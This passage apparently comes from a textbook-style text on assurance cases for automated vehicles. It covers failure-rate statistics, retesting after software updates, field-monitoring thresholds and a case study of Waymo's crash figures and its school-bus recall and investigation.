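The tests may also have missed rare situations. If 1 in 25,000 encounters involves a kind of clothing that hides people from the network, there is a 14% chance that the tests did not include it. The car could then fail every time it meets somebody dressed that way. The second search is little help if the simulator doesn't contain that clothing.

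The counter-argument about drivers also remains unanswered. If drivers look away more often, there will be more encounters in which only AEB can prevent a collision. The car could still fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these encounters while hitting more people than before. To answer this, the developers would need evidence about how drivers behave, which no test of the network provides.

The developers could collect about 32,500 more encounters on unlit streets and, if the car brakes in all of them, make the same claim for those streets with the same two allowances. Otherwise they should limit the claim to lit streets and state that they have not shown the car to be safe enough for people crossing in the dark.

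## After release: software changes, field monitoring and Waymo's school-bus recall

The specimen case for braking at night assumes that the software stays the same, but manufacturers keep changing it. After each change, they have to work out how much of the old evidence still applies.

### Evidence from an earlier version

The 50,000 failure-free encounters in that case support an upper bound on the failure rate of only the network that was tested. If the developers retrain it to detect cyclists better, any of its parameters can change, so it may also respond differently to pedestrians. Even a new random seed can change how a network behaves in unusual conditions.

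The old result still helps if developers can limit the effect of the change, because

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of encounters in which only the new version fails

The tests showed an old failure rate of at most 0.6 in 10,000. To keep the total within 1 in 10,000, developers must show that the last term is at most 0.4 in 10,000, which takes about 75,000 independent comparisons without a new failure. Testing the new version from scratch would take only 30,000 encounters, so reusing the old result saves work only if each comparison takes much less work than a new encounter.

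Developers can compare the new network with the old one by replaying recordings, without any new driving. If the new network detects everybody in time in recordings of the original 50,000 encounters, the same limit applies to it as to the old one. This works only if the developers did not use those recordings to guide the retraining. A recording also shows only what happened after the old car's actions. If the new car drives off where the old one waited, developers need a simulator to find out what happens next.

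A change can also cause a failure through a part of the system that nobody touched. Developers therefore need to know which parts each safety claim depends on and re-test the claim when any of them changes.

### Indicators and thresholds

Field monitoring means measuring how a system behaves in ordinary use after release. It is most useful when each measured quantity, or indicator, corresponds to part of the assurance case and has a threshold that triggers a response. The specimen case might have these three indicators.

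| Part of the case | Indicator | Response above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 encounters | Encounters in which the car should have braked but did not | Find the cause, and restrict use or withdraw the update |
| Allowance for fog and snow | Share of encounters in fog or snow | Recalculate the allowance |
| Counter-argument about inattentive drivers | How often drivers look away from the road | Warn drivers and reconsider the limit |

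A lower threshold for investigating failures reduces the delay in noticing a problem but causes more false alarms. Suppose a fleet has 20,000 encounters a week, so that a failure rate exactly at the limit produces an average of two failures a week. If the developers investigate whenever they see six or more in a week, they will have a false alarm about once in 60 weeks. A fivefold increase in the failure rate would have a 93% chance of triggering an investigation in the first week, but a doubling would take about five weeks on average to trigger one. With a threshold of four, the developers would usually notice a doubling within two weeks, but they would have a false alarm about every seven weeks.

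Monitoring also needs to catch failures that the system doesn't detect. A car that misses a pedestrian may not record the encounter. A second sensor, the driver's braking or a camera outside the car can supply the missing evidence.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs about 4,000 driverless robotaxis in US cities. It regularly publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. The latest covers 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, ranging from about 9 million in Atlanta to 92 million in Phoenix. The table also uses figures from Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

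| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Crashes Waymo had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | About 185 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | About 80 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% | 86 | 6 or 7 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | About 3 |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with the US road safety agency, NHTSA, and compares them with human crash rates on surface streets. According to Clubic, those human rates come from police reports and local mileage, with a 32% correction for injury crashes that drivers never report. Without the correction, the 82% reduction would still be roughly 75%. The figure for serious crashes is less precise because it is based on only about three crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly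 right.

Researchers at IIHS, the insurers' institute that tested AEB at night, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in a study covering about 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). To make the two figures comparable, the researchers judged which crashes in the federal reports an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

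Critics object to the comparison with the average driver, who may be distracted or have an old car. Some think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that aggregate figures can serve as public relations that plays down unusual failures.

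The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on these streets is nonetheless fairly strong, because two different methods agree and the difference is large. But the 271 million miles include many versions of the software, and the comparison counts only crashes, so driving past stopped school buses without hitting anyone would not change any figure in the table.

### How a changed prediction method led cars past school buses

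US drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. According to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, every state requires drivers in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median. The bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, because children may cross the road.

Waymo described its cars' failure to stay stopped in a notice of 10 December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It happened as follows:

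1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus.
2. An existing feature told it not to block priority vehicles, which include school buses.
3. Software released on 20 August 2025 had changed how the car predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the car sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus.
4. It moved off to get out of the way, while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

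The notice does not state whether the predictor is machine-learned, but a learned one could cause the same problem. A test of prediction alone might not have revealed the problem, because the failure also depended on the feature in step 2. A test that only required the car to stop for the bus would have missed it too, because, like SMIRK's braking test, it would have recorded a success before the dangerous part began.

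A similar conflict of priorities arose on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could enter construction zones at speed because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards or did not recognise the zone. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways and the company halted freeway service nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events covered by its November recall.

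### The hotfix and the passings that followed

Waymo's monitoring found the school-bus problem. Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September, soon after the August release reached most of the fleet. In October, engineers investigating an increase in such events found the cause. On 30 October the company decided on a hotfix, an update outside the normal schedule, and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". The recall notice does not describe the validation. It lists 12 related citations and no collisions.

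Some Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses probably did so for a reason other than the one given in the recall notice. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, which suggests that at least one happened before the August software release. Fixing the cause in the notice would not necessarily prevent such a case.

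The best public counts come from Austin, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. A district letter reported that Waymo cars had passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation there by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists more on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, mentions another on 14 January.

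That makes at least five passings in roughly five school weeks after the fix, compared with about 19 in the 13 weeks before it. With so few events, the later rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3 a week. The update did not stop the passings, but the counts are consistent with either a reduction of more than three quarters or no improvement.

In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars. An official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Even if the test had included 100 independent encounters without a failure, it would only have shown that the failure rate was below about 3%.

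### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The passing on 12 January happened differently, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On a clear, dry morning, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and the car drove past the bus.

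Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Referring uncertain cases to assistants is a sensible precaution, but the assistants' mistakes then count towards the system's failure rate. Suppose a car refers 2% of the stopped buses it meets and the assistants answer wrongly 1% of the time. If the car always follows the answer and every mistake sends it past the bus, those mistakes alone cause a violation in 1 of every 5,000 encounters. A test of the car's software without the assistants would miss all of these violations.

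### The recall query and Waymo's reply

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, but opening the query does not mean the agency has concluded that the fix failed.

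Even if a fix worked fairly well, most incidents could still come after it, because the period after it is longer. If 20 incidents happened in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. NHTSA treats the number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures.

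Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in January that none of the Austin events involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars performed better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo said in its reply to the query that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

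If that is right, it is good evidence of improvement in Austin. April to early November included roughly 20 school weeks. Even at 0.3 passings a week, the lowest plausible rate after the fix, the chance of no passings in that time would be only about 1 in 400. This assumes that the cameras and the police worked as before and that Waymo's cars met as many buses. A lack of citations is much weaker evidence where buses have no cameras. The lack of citations in Austin is also compatible with NHTSA's statement, since the later incidents could mostly have happened between November and March.

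The comparison with human drivers is harder to check. By mid-January, Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations, 24 of them to Waymo, or at most 0.34% of the total. Waymo's cars did better than the average vehicle there only if they accounted for more than that share of encounters with stopped buses. A police official told Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of people who received one violation did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with individual drivers is slightly unfair, because one company's software drives many cars, but the figure shows why a district might expect a correction to work the first time.

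### What would support the narrow claim

Peña also said that Waymo's cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", so the company could test a claim about buses much faster than a claim about deaths. The table applies the zero-failure bound, assuming 5,000 independent encounters a week.

| Limit on the violation rate | Failure-free encounters, 95% confidence | School weeks needed | Violations still allowed |
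|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Under 1 | 5 a week |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 | 1 every 2 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 60 | 1 every 20 weeks |

Three thousand encounters without a violation would not rule out a rate of several violations a week. The strictest limit in the table would take more than a school year to test, and Waymo would probably change the software several times before then. It could combine encounters from different versions only if it showed, for instance by replaying recordings, that the changes had not made the cars behave worse around buses.

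The encounters would also have to cover situations where the cars failed. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the Atlanta case that prompted the first federal investigation. The car came from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus, which tests on straight roads would not cover. Each trial should last until the bus retracts its stop arm and include any answer from a remote assistant. Cameras on the buses should supply the count where possible.

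NHTSA asked for much of this information in December 2025. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requires Waymo to state how many times each vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus, which software it was running in each incident, and what part remote assistance played. It also asks for the measures and criteria Waymo used in its tests. If the agency also had the dates of the encounters, it could calculate a violation rate for each software version and see whether the November update lowered it.
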